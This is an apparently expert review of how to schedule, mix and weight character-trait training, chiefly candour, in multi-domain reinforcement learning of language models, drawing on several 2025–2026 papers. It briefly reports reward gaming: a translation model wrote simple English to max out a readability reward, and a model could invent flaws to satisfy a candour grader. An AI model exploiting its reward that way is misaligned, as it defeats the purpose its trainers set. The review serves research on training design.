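Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems and 7,500 chat prompts. They scored the mathematics by checking answers and the chat with a reward model. Training made two passes (epochs) through each domain's data, and the mixed run took as many steps as the two single-domain stages combined. Each score below is the average of three benchmarks in one domain.

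| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed 1:1 | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Training in either order caused forgetting. The chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 when mathematics training followed chat training, and the mathematics score fell from 61.3 to 60.0 when chat training came second. The first stage also limited what the model could learn in the second, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. Training on chat after mathematics gave a chat score 9.6 points lower than training on chat alone. For mathematics after chat, they report a gap of 1.3 points, but the scores they give, 61.3 and 60.4, differ by only 0.9. The reported 1.3 matches the drop in the mathematics score when chat training came second.

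Chat loses far more points than mathematics, partly because the two specialists are 44.6 points apart in chat and only 6.5 apart in mathematics. As a share of those gaps, the loss from rigidity was about 22% in chat and 14% in mathematics, and the loss from forgetting was about 15% in chat and 20% in mathematics. The mathematics figures are also fragile. The whole 0.9-point deficit comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems that each model attempted four times, and it amounts to five correct answers out of 120.

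Cai and colleagues explain rigidity by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training, so a model trained on mathematics first began the chat stage with less varied responses and explored less. They therefore recommend starting with domains that preserve entropy. Their explanation fits the account of signal loss, but it is plausible rather than established, because they compared entropy curves without changing entropy while holding the training order fixed.

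Stage length also mattered. Four epochs of chat followed by two of mathematics gave scores of 47.2 in chat and 61.6 in mathematics, close to both two-epoch specialists. When the second stage was four epochs of mathematics instead, the scores were 40.3 in chat and 60.0 in mathematics. A longer first stage may make a skill more durable, but a long second stage can still weaken it. This is a bad sign for training character first, because the general stage of a real run is usually much longer than the character stage.

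The better order also depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on chat alone gave a chat score of 29.2. Training on mathematics afterwards lowered it to −0.1 (one of the chat benchmarks allows negative scores). Training on mathematics first and then chat gave 31.0, with no sign of rigidity. A developer who followed the entropy advice and trained on chat first would have lost almost everything the model learned in the chat stage.

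Adding a third stage increased the risk that later training would lower scores on earlier skills. When Qwen was trained on mathematics, then chat, then instruction following, its mathematics score fell to 0.9. The order chat, mathematics, instruction following kept mathematics at 59.9 but left chat at 31.5. Mixing all three gave 59.3 on mathematics and 49.3 on chat. The fall to 0.9 may reflect a broken answer format more than lost ability. In a related test, mathematics scores dropped sharply during later chat training if the model had learned mathematics from a correctness reward alone, but kept improving if it had learned with a strict format reward.

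### Does a larger share remove the interference?

Cai and colleagues also mixed mathematics and chat in ratios of 1:9 and 9:1. Mathematics scores rose steadily with the share of mathematics, while chat scores followed no simple pattern. Even with 90% mathematics, the model scored below the one trained on mathematics alone.

Dilution probably explains little of that shortfall. Giving up a tenth of the prompts should slow learning by about a tenth, and mathematics had already levelled off, with training on mathematics alone scoring 61.3 after two epochs and 60.3 after four. Cai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to conflicting gradients and propose modular gradient surgery, which edits those gradients separately in each part of the network. But the one-point drop between two and four epochs also shows how much single runs can vary, so a gap of about that size would be weak evidence of conflict.

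The result is at least a reason not to assume that giving character a larger share of the training run will always close the gap. A developer would also be unlikely to give character 90% of a general run.

### Order and asymmetry among reasoning skills

The effects of training order are just as hard to predict when every reward comes from checking an answer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 examples of each. The model scored 38.3% on science after training on science alone, 40.8% when it trained on mathematics first, and 25.4% when it trained on mathematics afterwards. Training on science before mathematics also lowered its mathematics score to 77.8%, compared with 82.8% after training on mathematics alone.

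The results differed for other pairs. Science training lowered logic scores by 5.1 points when it came after logic training and by 7.6 points when it came before. Puzzle scores changed by at most 1.7 points in any pairing.

Training a skill last did not always protect it. In the sequences of mathematics, science and logic, logic scored 87.3% and 81.7% when it came first, and 75.9% and 63.8% when it came last. Logic was thus harmed more by the effects of earlier stages than by later forgetting, while science was harmed more by a later mathematics stage. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, though they suggest that pretraining covered some domains better than others. A developer can't tell in advance which of these patterns candour would follow.

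Mixing had the best average in both of the three-domain sets tested. For mathematics, science and logic, it averaged 71.9%, while the six possible orders ranged from 56.3% to 70.0%. With puzzles in place of logic, it averaged 47.7%, while the orders ranged from 41.4% to 47.0%. Mixing was only slightly better than the best order, but it avoided the bad orders without the need to test all six. It was not best for every skill, since mathematics reached 84.0% in one order and only 80.4% in the first mixed run.

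### Mixing compared with separate specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports much less interference than Cai and colleagues found. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. One mixed run performed about as well as five specialists combined into one model and used 58.3% of the GPU-hours. All the rewards were checkable, whereas Cai and colleagues used a reward model for chat and skipped the fine-tuning. Either difference could have affected the amount of interference. Character training uses a similar kind of reward to theirs, but it usually starts from a fine-tuned model.

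After the mixed run, the model was worse at judging whether its own solutions were right. This side effect bears on character because judging one's own work honestly is closer to candour than solving equations is. When the researchers asked each model to judge its solutions after reading the full reasoning behind them, the fine-tuned model scored 83.3 on average, the mixed model 58.1, and the combined specialists 81.0 or 82.3, depending on the method of combination. No reward had targeted this ability, and it declined while the benchmark scores rose. However, the mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and each specialist run 400, so longer training may account for part of the decline.

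*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared methods using the same five domains in the same proportions, and its results were less favourable to mixing. It started from two Qwen3 models that had already been instruction-tuned. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. IFBench tests whether a response obeys detailed constraints. The costs include training the specialist models for methods that need them.

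| Method | IFBench | Average of eight benchmarks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.3 | 57.0 | – |
| Five separate specialists | 49.0 | 63.9 | 5,220 |
| Mixed run | 39.8 | 62.3 | 3,042 |
| Specialists merged by adding weight changes | 41.0 | 63.7 | 5,220 |
| Specialists distilled into one model | 47.3 | 63.3 | 5,960 |

The averages are close, but the mixed run kept only about half of the specialist's gain in instruction following, which is the nearest published analogue to a small character objective. Instruction following made up 19% of the mix, and its weight changes were almost perpendicular to those of the other domains. When Wu and colleagues plotted its score against the number of instruction-following prompts seen, the mixed run closely tracked the specialist. The smaller gain is therefore due to dilution, which more prompts should fix. If an objective made up only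 5% of the mix, the run would need to be nearly four times as long to supply as many prompts.

*To Mix or To Merge* found no such shortfall. Its mixed model scored 61.2 on IFBench and its specialist scored 59.5, although the mixed run used about half as many instruction-following prompts. One difference between the two experiments is the starting model. A developer can't assume that a result from one starting model will hold for another, even with an identical mix.

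Merging, which adds up the specialists' weight changes, takes minutes once the specialists exist, but it kept little more than half of the gain on IFBench. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, averaging the models preserved the mathematics score at 59.6 but left the chat score at 6.9. An objective that shares little with the others seems to fare badly when merging scales down its weight change.

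### Distilling specialists into one model

Distillation preserved instruction following much better. In the variant that Wu and colleagues used, called on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and the specialist for that prompt calculates how probable it finds each token. The training signal for a token is

log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student is replying to the flawed business plan and gives the word "unfortunately" a probability of 0.1, while a candid specialist gives it 0.4. If the student writes that word, the signal is log 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the word more likely. Every token gets such a signal, so distillation can train the student even when all the sampled replies flatter the user and GRPO produces no update.

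In Su and colleagues' experiments with judge models, distillation recovered most or all of the mixed model's shortfall against the specialists. On a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the specialists averaged 75.1% over 16 sets of test questions, the mixed model 72.7% and the distilled student 76.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 77.4%, 71.5% and 75.4%, so distillation recovered about two-thirds of the shortfall. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the specialists had already trained on the data that the student then reused.

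The domains still competed for influence during distillation. Each of the three supplied the same number of prompts, but mathematics produced 63% of the generated tokens and safety only 15%. Su and colleagues reweighted the updates to count each domain equally. Without this step, safety accuracy fell by 2.5 points and code by 3.4, while mathematics hardly changed. Replies that tell a user about a flaw are often shorter than mathematical derivations, so training for candour could lose influence in the same way.

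Sending each prompt to only one specialist is a more serious problem for character. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt belonging to several domains may lose its secondary criteria. A trait such as candour is needed everywhere, so it is a secondary criterion on almost every prompt. If mathematics prompts go to a specialist that never learned candour, distillation trains the student to imitate that specialist's manner as well as its mathematics. The student will then probably learn to be candid only in some contexts, for example when it assesses a business plan but not when it checks a faulty proof.

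One possible solution is to make every specialist candid, either by training character into the common starting model or by placing a description of the trait in each specialist's context during distillation. Su and colleagues did something similar to the second when they showed short lists of judging criteria to the specialists but not to the student. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points overall, with the largest gain in safety, and lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. Maiya and colleagues gave their teacher model a constitution in the same way, but nobody has tested this method on a trait across several specialists.

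Distillation takes more compute than any other schedule here. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training the specialists and then distilling them took 1.14 times the GPU-hours of training the specialists alone for the smaller model, and 1.19 times for the larger. Mixed runs took 0.58 and 0.67 times the specialists' GPU-hours. The student also tends to copy its teachers' errors. The form of distillation Su and colleagues used requires access to the specialists' token probabilities, and all the models must use the same tokenizer.

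### Protecting an earlier stage

A developer who trains character first can try to stop later stages from undoing it. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) does this by restricting the direction of later updates.

After each stage, the method finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of each layer's weight change, and uses them to represent what the stage taught. In later stages, it splits each proposed update into three parts. It multiplies the part that goes along an earlier direction by 1.2 and the part that goes against one by 0.2, and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If an earlier stage taught candour, an update that would have moved the model one unit away from it now moves it a fifth of a unit, so later training can still reverse what the model learned, but more slowly.

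Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, training instruction following first, then chat, then mathematics. Without protection, the instruction-following score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in its own stage and slipped to 36.7 by the end, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Their full system ended at 38.1, but it also used a better reward model for chat. With that reward model in both runs, protection raised instruction following from 37.0 to 38.1, chat from 45.0 to 46.9 and mathematics from 62.0 to 62.9. These are modest gains from a single random seed. (They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, but several of the baseline scores match figures from Cai and colleagues digit for digit under the names of different benchmarks, so the Qwen3-4B results are safer to rely on.)

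When the researchers strengthened the protection by removing every component along earlier directions, helpful or harmful, the average loss on earlier domains fell to 0.4 points, from 1.5 in the unprotected run. But the later stages learned less, so the overall score was only 48.7, compared with 50.7 for the full system.

The method needed less than 1% extra computation, which is a small addition for anyone who already trains in stages. It is less clear whether it would protect candour, because the directions it protects in the weights come from the prompts used in the character stage. If that stage taught candour only about business plans, there would be no candour about code reviews for the method to protect.

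### Choosing a schedule for a trait needed in every domain

The best starting choice is to mix character prompts into the general training run throughout, drawing them from every domain the run covers. They should include faulty proofs and buggy programs as well as bad business plans. Results for separate stages depend too much on the order, the model and the length of each stage to support a general rule. With distillation, the student learns a trait on mathematics prompts only if the mathematics specialist has it. Mixing also takes fewer resources than other ways of getting one model from several objectives. It is known to dilute character training, but a developer can reduce this by adding more character prompts.

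If the starting model is almost never candid, a short character stage should come first, so that the mixed run produces some candid replies to reward. This stage could use supervised examples or documents about the intended character. The developer should then keep character prompts in the mix, because a long general stage could weaken a trait trained only at the start.

If the trait stalls in the mixed run well below the level a specialist run reaches, and more character prompts don't help, distillation from specialists that all have the trait becomes worth the extra effort. The same applies if the mixed run reaches the target on its own character prompts but damages something that wasn't rewarded, as happened to self-judgement in *To Mix or To Merge*.

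Cost can also determine the order, because a developer who can't afford to repeat a finished model's general training has to train character last. Including some general prompts in that final stage should limit the damage to skills. Reinforcement learning also needs the model's sampled replies to differ in candour, so the developer should check this beforehand and, if they don't, start the stage with supervised examples. A short retraining on general skills afterwards may repair some of the damage, but it could weaken the trait.

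A small pilot on the developer's own model could overturn any of these conclusions. The training order that worked well for Qwen severely degraded chat on Llama, and the same five-domain mix weakened instruction following in one experiment but not in another. Two or three short runs with different schedules, scored for candour in every domain, would give the developer better evidence than any of the published comparisons.

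## Choosing the share, the weights and the scale of the rewards

Even a short pilot needs a starting share for the character objective and, if two graders score the same reply, a starting weight for the trait reward. How strongly the share affects the model also depends on the length of the objective's gradient, and the effect of the weight also depends on how much that reward varies among replies to the same prompt.

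### Equal shares, unequal gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* describes training runs on three small instruction-tuned models, with every task sampled with equal probability. Some runs combined competition-style coding, a number puzzle, mathematics problems and questions about financial tables. The squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, a ratio of about 3.9 in length. Other runs used three mathematics datasets, and the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others, which gives the length ratio of 5.7 mentioned earlier.

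The tasks with longer gradients weren't the ones with the most left to learn. Coding had one of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest gain in the second half of training, even though its gradient was still the longest. The researchers also tried sampling tasks according to gradient length, with at least 10% for each task. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by as much as 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. They conclude that gradient length is a poor guide to how much a task can gain, but not that such sampling always hurts.

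The usual training statistics didn't explain the imbalance either. Within a task, the gradient was larger when the advantages were larger, but this relationship didn't hold between tasks. Average reward, prompt length and response length didn't explain the differences between tasks any better. These runs had no character objective, so a developer has to measure the size of the candour gradient.

The squared length of a batch gradient overestimates that of the true gradient because it includes sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. If 26 prompts in a batch of 512 are about character, their gradient has about 19 times as much of this noise as the gradient from the other 486, assuming that single prompts are equally noisy. *Imbalanced Gradients* corrects for this by splitting each task's samples in half, computing a gradient from each half and taking the inner product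 of the two. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its contribution averages out to zero.

An imbalance of this size changes how much a 5% share contributes. With gradients of equal length, a 5% share makes the character contribution one nineteenth as long as the general one. To keep that ratio, the developer needs a share of about 23% if the general gradient is 5.7 times longer than the character gradient, and about 0.9% if the character gradient is 5.7 times longer.

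A developer who can't write that many character prompts can instead multiply the advantages for the prompts they have. Multiplying the trait reward would have no effect under standard GRPO, as noted earlier. Doubling the advantages has the same effect on the average update as doubling the number of prompts, but it also doubles the noise from a small sample.

### Rewards with different scales

When both graders score the same reply, the spread of their scores matters as much as the weights. Suppose that, among replies to one prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and trait scores 0.2, the two are uncorrelated, and both have a weight of 1. The standard deviation of the total is then √(2.0² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.01. A reply of average helpfulness that is one standard deviation more candid than average gets an advantage of 0.2 / 2.01, or about 0.1. A reply of average candour that is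 one standard deviation more helpful than average gets about 1.0, so helpfulness has ten times the influence despite the equal weights.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general rule. For large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ that of the total, and Xᵢ the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. With no covariance this is σᵢ/σ, or 0.1 for the trait in the example.

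The formula also shows that a weak negative correlation with helpfulness can cancel a small-scale reward. If helpfulness and candour have a correlation of −0.1, their covariance is −0.04, which exactly cancels candour's variance of 0.04 and leaves the advantage uncorrelated with candour. At a correlation of −0.2, candour's correlation with the advantage is about −0.1, and training makes candour rarer even though the grader rewards it at full weight.

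The spread of a reward's scores matters only within a group of replies to the same prompt. A helpfulness model may give scores from 0 to 10 across all prompts and still have little influence if it scores the replies to each prompt almost identically. The developer therefore has to measure the spread within real groups of replies.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes wrote simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula scored as almost perfect. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the outputs after GRPO were not in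 Chinese, up from 14.7% before training.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both reverse the order of two operations. GRPO adds the rewards and then standardises the total. The newer methods standardise each reward within the group first and then add:

Aᵢ = w₁(r₁ᵢ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙᵢ − μₙ)/σₙ.

MO-GRPO gives every reward a weight of 1. GDPO allows different weights, and then standardises the sums across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the gradient step larger. If K equally weighted rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. In the example, helpfulness and candour would each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, instead of 1.0 and 0.1.

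Normalising each reward separately also keeps some of the information that adding the rewards first would lose. The table applies GDPO, without its batch step, to the earlier example of two replies and two yes-or-no rewards.

| Rewards of first reply | Rewards of second reply | Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | One | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
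| Neither | Both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Under GDPO, a reward that differs between the two replies contributes ±0.71, and a reward that is equal for both contributes 0. When both rewards favor the same reply, the contributions add up to ±1.41, so a reply that is both candid and helpful gets twice the reinforcement of a reply with only one of these qualities.

With equal weights, GDPO recovers no signal when three replies score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, because the two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that GDPO also recovers a signal when the totals tie in this way.

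In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they instead just removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

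They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Before training, it solved 29.8% of the AIME competition problems but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. Training with GRPO reduced the overlong answers to 10.8% but also lowered accuracy to 23.1%. With GDPO, 6.5% of answers were overlong and accuracy was 29.4%.

MO-GRPO largely removed the translation failures. Only 5.6% of its outputs in the Chinese experiment were in the wrong language, and the judge preferred its Japanese translations to the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons. Its advantage over GRPO shrank when Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for writing in the wrong language. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's Chinese translations to the original model's in 71.5% of comparisons, and MO-GRPO's in 74.0%.

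Later comparisons by other groups found smaller and less consistent gains from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) rewarded science answers for accuracy and format. GDPO was 3.5 points ahead on one model, level on another and 0.7 points behind on a third. The rewards in these papers mostly had similar ranges already, which may be why normalising them separately made little difference.

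Hu and colleagues' method beat both on average at all four sizes, but it wouldn't increase the relative influence of a trait whose reward has a small scale. It changes the number GRPO divides the total by, and that number is the same for every reward in the group, so helpfulness would still have ten times the influence of candour in the example.

Unlike most of the rewards in these tests, trait rewards are usually graded scores based on a model's judgement. The closest evidence comes from *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to describe images. A language model judged how correct, complete and well written each caption was on continuous scales. Normalising each reward separately and then applying the weights gave better captions than standard GRPO.

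### When separate normalisation weakens the trait

Separate normalisation strengthens the trait only if trait scores vary less than helpfulness scores within a group. The four replies to the flawed business plan don't meet this condition, because their yes-or-no candour scores have a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.24 for their helpfulness scores.

| Reply to the flawed plan | GRPO, equal weights | Separate normalisation, equal weights |
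|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | −0.71 | +0.18 |
| Praise with small tips | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| Names the flaw, offers a fix | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| Names the flaw bluntly | +0.71 | −0.18 |

Candour dominated the raw total because its scores were more spread out. With equal scales, the two rewards nearly cancel because their correlation is −0.97, leaving warm praise with a positive advantage and blunt candour with a negative one. The candour weight must then exceed 0.97 to make candid replies more likely on average, whereas 0.4 was enough on the raw scale.

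Ichihara and colleagues found a similar standstill in a chat experiment that combined a preference model, which tends to score long answers higher, with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost exactly where Llama started. They regard staying close to the original model as the right outcome when two important rewards oppose each other. That may suit translation or chat, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to make an agreeable model candid.

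Liang and colleagues object more broadly that even separately normalised rewards end up in a single update, where their gradients can still interfere. Normalisation corrects the scale of the scores but not the direction of the gradients. They instead train a separate prefix for each reward and combine the resulting next-token scores while the model writes. This method had the best overall score on all three of their science models, but the memory and computation it needs grow with the number of rewards.

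### A noisy trait grader

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a grader's noise, as in the earlier case of eight flattering replies. Normalising each reward separately before adding them can cause the same problem. Suppose the trait scores differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0. If the scores are added first and the sum is normalised, the error changes the advantages by about 0.005. If each reward is normalised separately, the error affects the advantages as much as helpfulness does.

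Yes-or-no graders have a similar problem when the trait is rare. If a grader wrongly passes one of 16 flattering replies, that reply gets a trait advantage of +3.75. If the model is candid in 2% of its replies and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the rest, about half of all passes are errors.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable problem in models trained to act over many steps. Prompts whose responses all earned nearly the same reward still produced substantial gradients, but these contained almost no useful signal. Performance improved when the researchers trained only on the prompts with the highest reward variance at each training step. This filter has a drawback for a rare trait, because a group with a single candid reply also has low variance and may be dropped.

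The error can also be systematic. The blog post *Does model size matter?*, which extends the work of Maiya and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train a sycophantic persona. Its reward model had learned to distinguish a teacher model's replies from a student's, but its scores turned out to depend more on style than on character. When training started from the ordinary instruct model, this reward gave no useful signal and the persona never developed. Normalising such a reward separately would give differences in style the same influence as helpfulness.

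A fixed scale avoids much of the amplification. Dividing by a fixed trait standard deviation of 0.2, for example, would keep a random error of 0.01 at 0.05 units. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and used them throughout. This worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO, which suggests that rewards need a sensible scale but not fresh normalisation for every group. They warn that reward statistics differ between domains, which can make learning unstable, so a developer should estimate the scale on character prompts from every domain in the run.

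Ichihara and colleagues also point out that equal weights are a poor choice when one reward model is less reliable than another. They suggest weights that reflect confidence in each model, but leave the method for choosing them to future work.

### When changing the weight has no effect

Weights may not work as intended even when the rewards are scaled correctly. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to maximise the easier reward first. In their mathematics experiments, staying within 4,000 tokens was much easier than finding the right answer. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. This happened with both GRPO and GDPO.

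Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight then relaxed the limit gradually, as the researchers had intended.

An agreeable chat model can probably earn the helpfulness reward more easily than the candour reward. The equivalent design gives a reply its helpfulness score only if it passes the trait grader. Both flattering replies to the business plan would then score zero, and the candid ones would score higher at any candour weight. The grader's mistakes matter more under this design, because a wrongly failed reply loses both rewards. The grader must also pass uncritical replies to good plans, or the model will learn to invent flaws.

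### Adaptive data mixing

Some methods change each objective's share during training. *PiKE*, which Google researchers developed for pretraining, periodically updates the share w_k of task k:

w_k ← w_k × exp(ζ₁‖g_k‖² − ζ₂σ_k²/2b).

Here g_k is the task gradient, σ_k² is its variance across examples, b is the batch size, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are tuning constants. The software then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Share moves from tasks with small or noisy gradients to tasks with large, consistent ones.

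In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters was trained on English, Hindi and German. Compared with giving each language an equal share, PiKE improved English perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 11.1 to 9.5. Perplexity worsened from 4.5 to 5.3 in Hindi and from 9.3 to 13.9 in German. Average accuracy on a common-sense test still rose from 27.5% to 28.7%, because a large gain in English outweighed a loss in German.

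A character objective could lose out in the same way. When the model is almost never candid, most groups contain no differences, so the gradient is short and the objective's share shrinks. Noise from the trait grader lowers the share further. Small differences compound because the updates are multiplicative. If the exponent is 0.1 lower for character than for the general objective at every update, a 5% share falls to 1.9% after ten updates and 0.7% after twenty. Sampling by gradient length also failed in *Imbalanced Gradients*, which is another reason to doubt that this kind of rule suits reinforcement learning, although PiKE also accounts for noise.

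A variant called Fair-PiKE favours tasks with a higher loss. At a moderate setting, it nearly restored German, with a perplexity of 9.5, and average accuracy rose to 28.9%. At a stronger setting, German perplexity improved to 8.9, but Hindi perplexity worsened to 6.3. Losses are hard to compare in a mixed reinforcement learning run, since a score of 0.6 for candour doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 for mathematics. A developer could use each objective's distance from its target instead of its loss.

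Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, designed a curriculum for reinforcement learning that also considers whether training on one domain helps the others. Each step trains on a single domain, and the software chooses domains with higher scores more often. The score is

S = 0.2 L + 0.8 T,

where L measures how large the domain's advantages have recently been, relative to the running average, and T how well its gradient aligns with those of the other domains. T runs from about 0 for the least aligned domain to about 1 for the best aligned.

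They tested the full curriculum on mathematics, coding, logic, simulation, tables and science. It averaged 33.9% accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 31.8% for random sampling and 32.1% for a rule based on L alone. On Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 31.3%, 29.2% and 28.5%. The rule based on L used about half of its steps on science after that domain produced large advantages early in training. The full curriculum gave less time to mathematics and coding, whose gradients aligned least with the rest, but still scored higher than random sampling on most mathematics and coding benchmarks.

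That last result may not apply to candour. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already saturated the models with mathematics and code, and that practice in other domains carried over. An agreeable model has no such head start in candour. If it is rarely candid, L is low, and if its character gradient is perpendicular to the others or conflicts with them, T is close to 0. A negative cosine would then reduce the character share while general training is eroding the trait.

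How far the share falls depends on the softmax temperature, which sets how strongly the sampling favours high scores. Suppose candour has L = −1 and T = 0, for a score of −0.2, and six other domains each score 0.44. At the published temperature of 0.85, and without the small bonus for rarely sampled domains, candour would get about 7% of the steps, half of an equal share. At a temperature of 0.1, it would get about one step in 3,600. Yang and colleagues chose a high temperature partly to prevent this, and they also begin each pass through the data with five rounds that each cycle through every domain. They tested only rewards that software can check.

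The simplest way to protect character training is for the developer to set its share by hand and let the adaptive rule divide the rest of the run among the general domains. A guaranteed minimum, like the 10% in *Imbalanced Gradients*, is a weaker safeguard, because an objective that the rule disfavours will usually stay at the minimum.

### Setting a first share and weight

No published formula gives the right share for a character trait, but a developer can choose a reasonable starting point from a few measurements and then correct it.

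1. Sample 16 replies to each of a few hundred character prompts from the starting model. Record how often replies are candid, how many groups contain both candid and uncandid replies, and the spread of each grader's scores within groups. Grade some replies twice and check others by hand. If repeated grades of the same reply differ as much as grades of different replies, improve the grader before training.

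2. Choose the share by the number of groups that will produce an update. Suppose the developer wants 20 such groups in a batch of 512 prompts. If the model is candid 10% of the time, about 81% of groups are mixed, so a share of about 5% is enough (OpenAI also used about 5% in one run). If it is candid 2% of the time, only 28% are mixed and the share must be about 14%. The target of 20 is a judgement, and for very rare traits a short supervised stage is cheaper than a very large share.

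3. If both graders score the same replies, divide each score by a fixed standard deviation from the first step and start with weights of 1. Then check the correlation ρ between the two scores within groups. The candour weight must exceed −ρ times the helpfulness weight, or training will make candour rarer. At ρ = −0.3, for example, the minimum is 0.3, and a weight of 1 leaves a comfortable margin.

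4. Run a pilot of a few hundred steps and measure the length of each objective's gradient with the split-batch method. If the general gradient is much longer, raise the character share or multiply the character advantages.

5. Change one setting at a time, and by a factor of at least two, since Liu and colleagues saw almost no response to smaller changes in weight. If the trait improves steadily but too slowly, increase the share. If a larger share makes no difference, more data is unlikely to help, just as mathematics stayed slightly below its specialist level even with 90% of the prompts. If changing the weight makes no difference, make the easier reward conditional on the harder one.

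6. Repeat the measurements during the main run. As candour becomes common, the spread of trait scores changes, and so does the influence of a fixed weight. Once nearly all replies are candid, most groups produce no update, and the developer can move some of the character share to harder prompts on which the model still flatters the user.

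## What a small share of character data has achieved

In the worked example above, 5% of the prompts was enough for a model that was already candid in a tenth of its replies. Jagadeesh and colleagues devoted the same share of an OpenAI run to character-like traits, in the most direct published test of whether such a small share of a mixed run can change a model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's 5% run

The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) and "metacognitive transparency" (showing assumptions and doubts clearly enough for a person to inspect). A language model wrote the training conversations, each pairing one trait with one of twelve domains such as medicine, law or mathematics. The researchers steered the model towards cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be adequate. Each conversation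 had its own grading criteria.

They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One trained only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, trait conversations replaced 5% of that data. On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the standard model averaged 0.406 and the trait model 0.607. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

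| Trait | Standard data only | With 5% trait data | Part of the gap to a score of 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 27% |
| Metacognitive transparency | 0.323 | 0.467 | 21% |
| Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 | 28% |
| Planning for what could go wrong | 0.372 | 0.576 | 32% |
| Protecting the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 | 45% |
| Open criteria over prestige | 0.515 | 0.752 | 49% |
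| Fairness whoever the parties are | 0.532 | 0.764 | 50% |

With a 5% share of character data, all seven traits improved, including corrigibility, which had the lowest score under standard training. If the general objective blocked character learning at this share, the two models would have scored about the same. The result is therefore good evidence against a 5% share being generally too small for a trait to improve.

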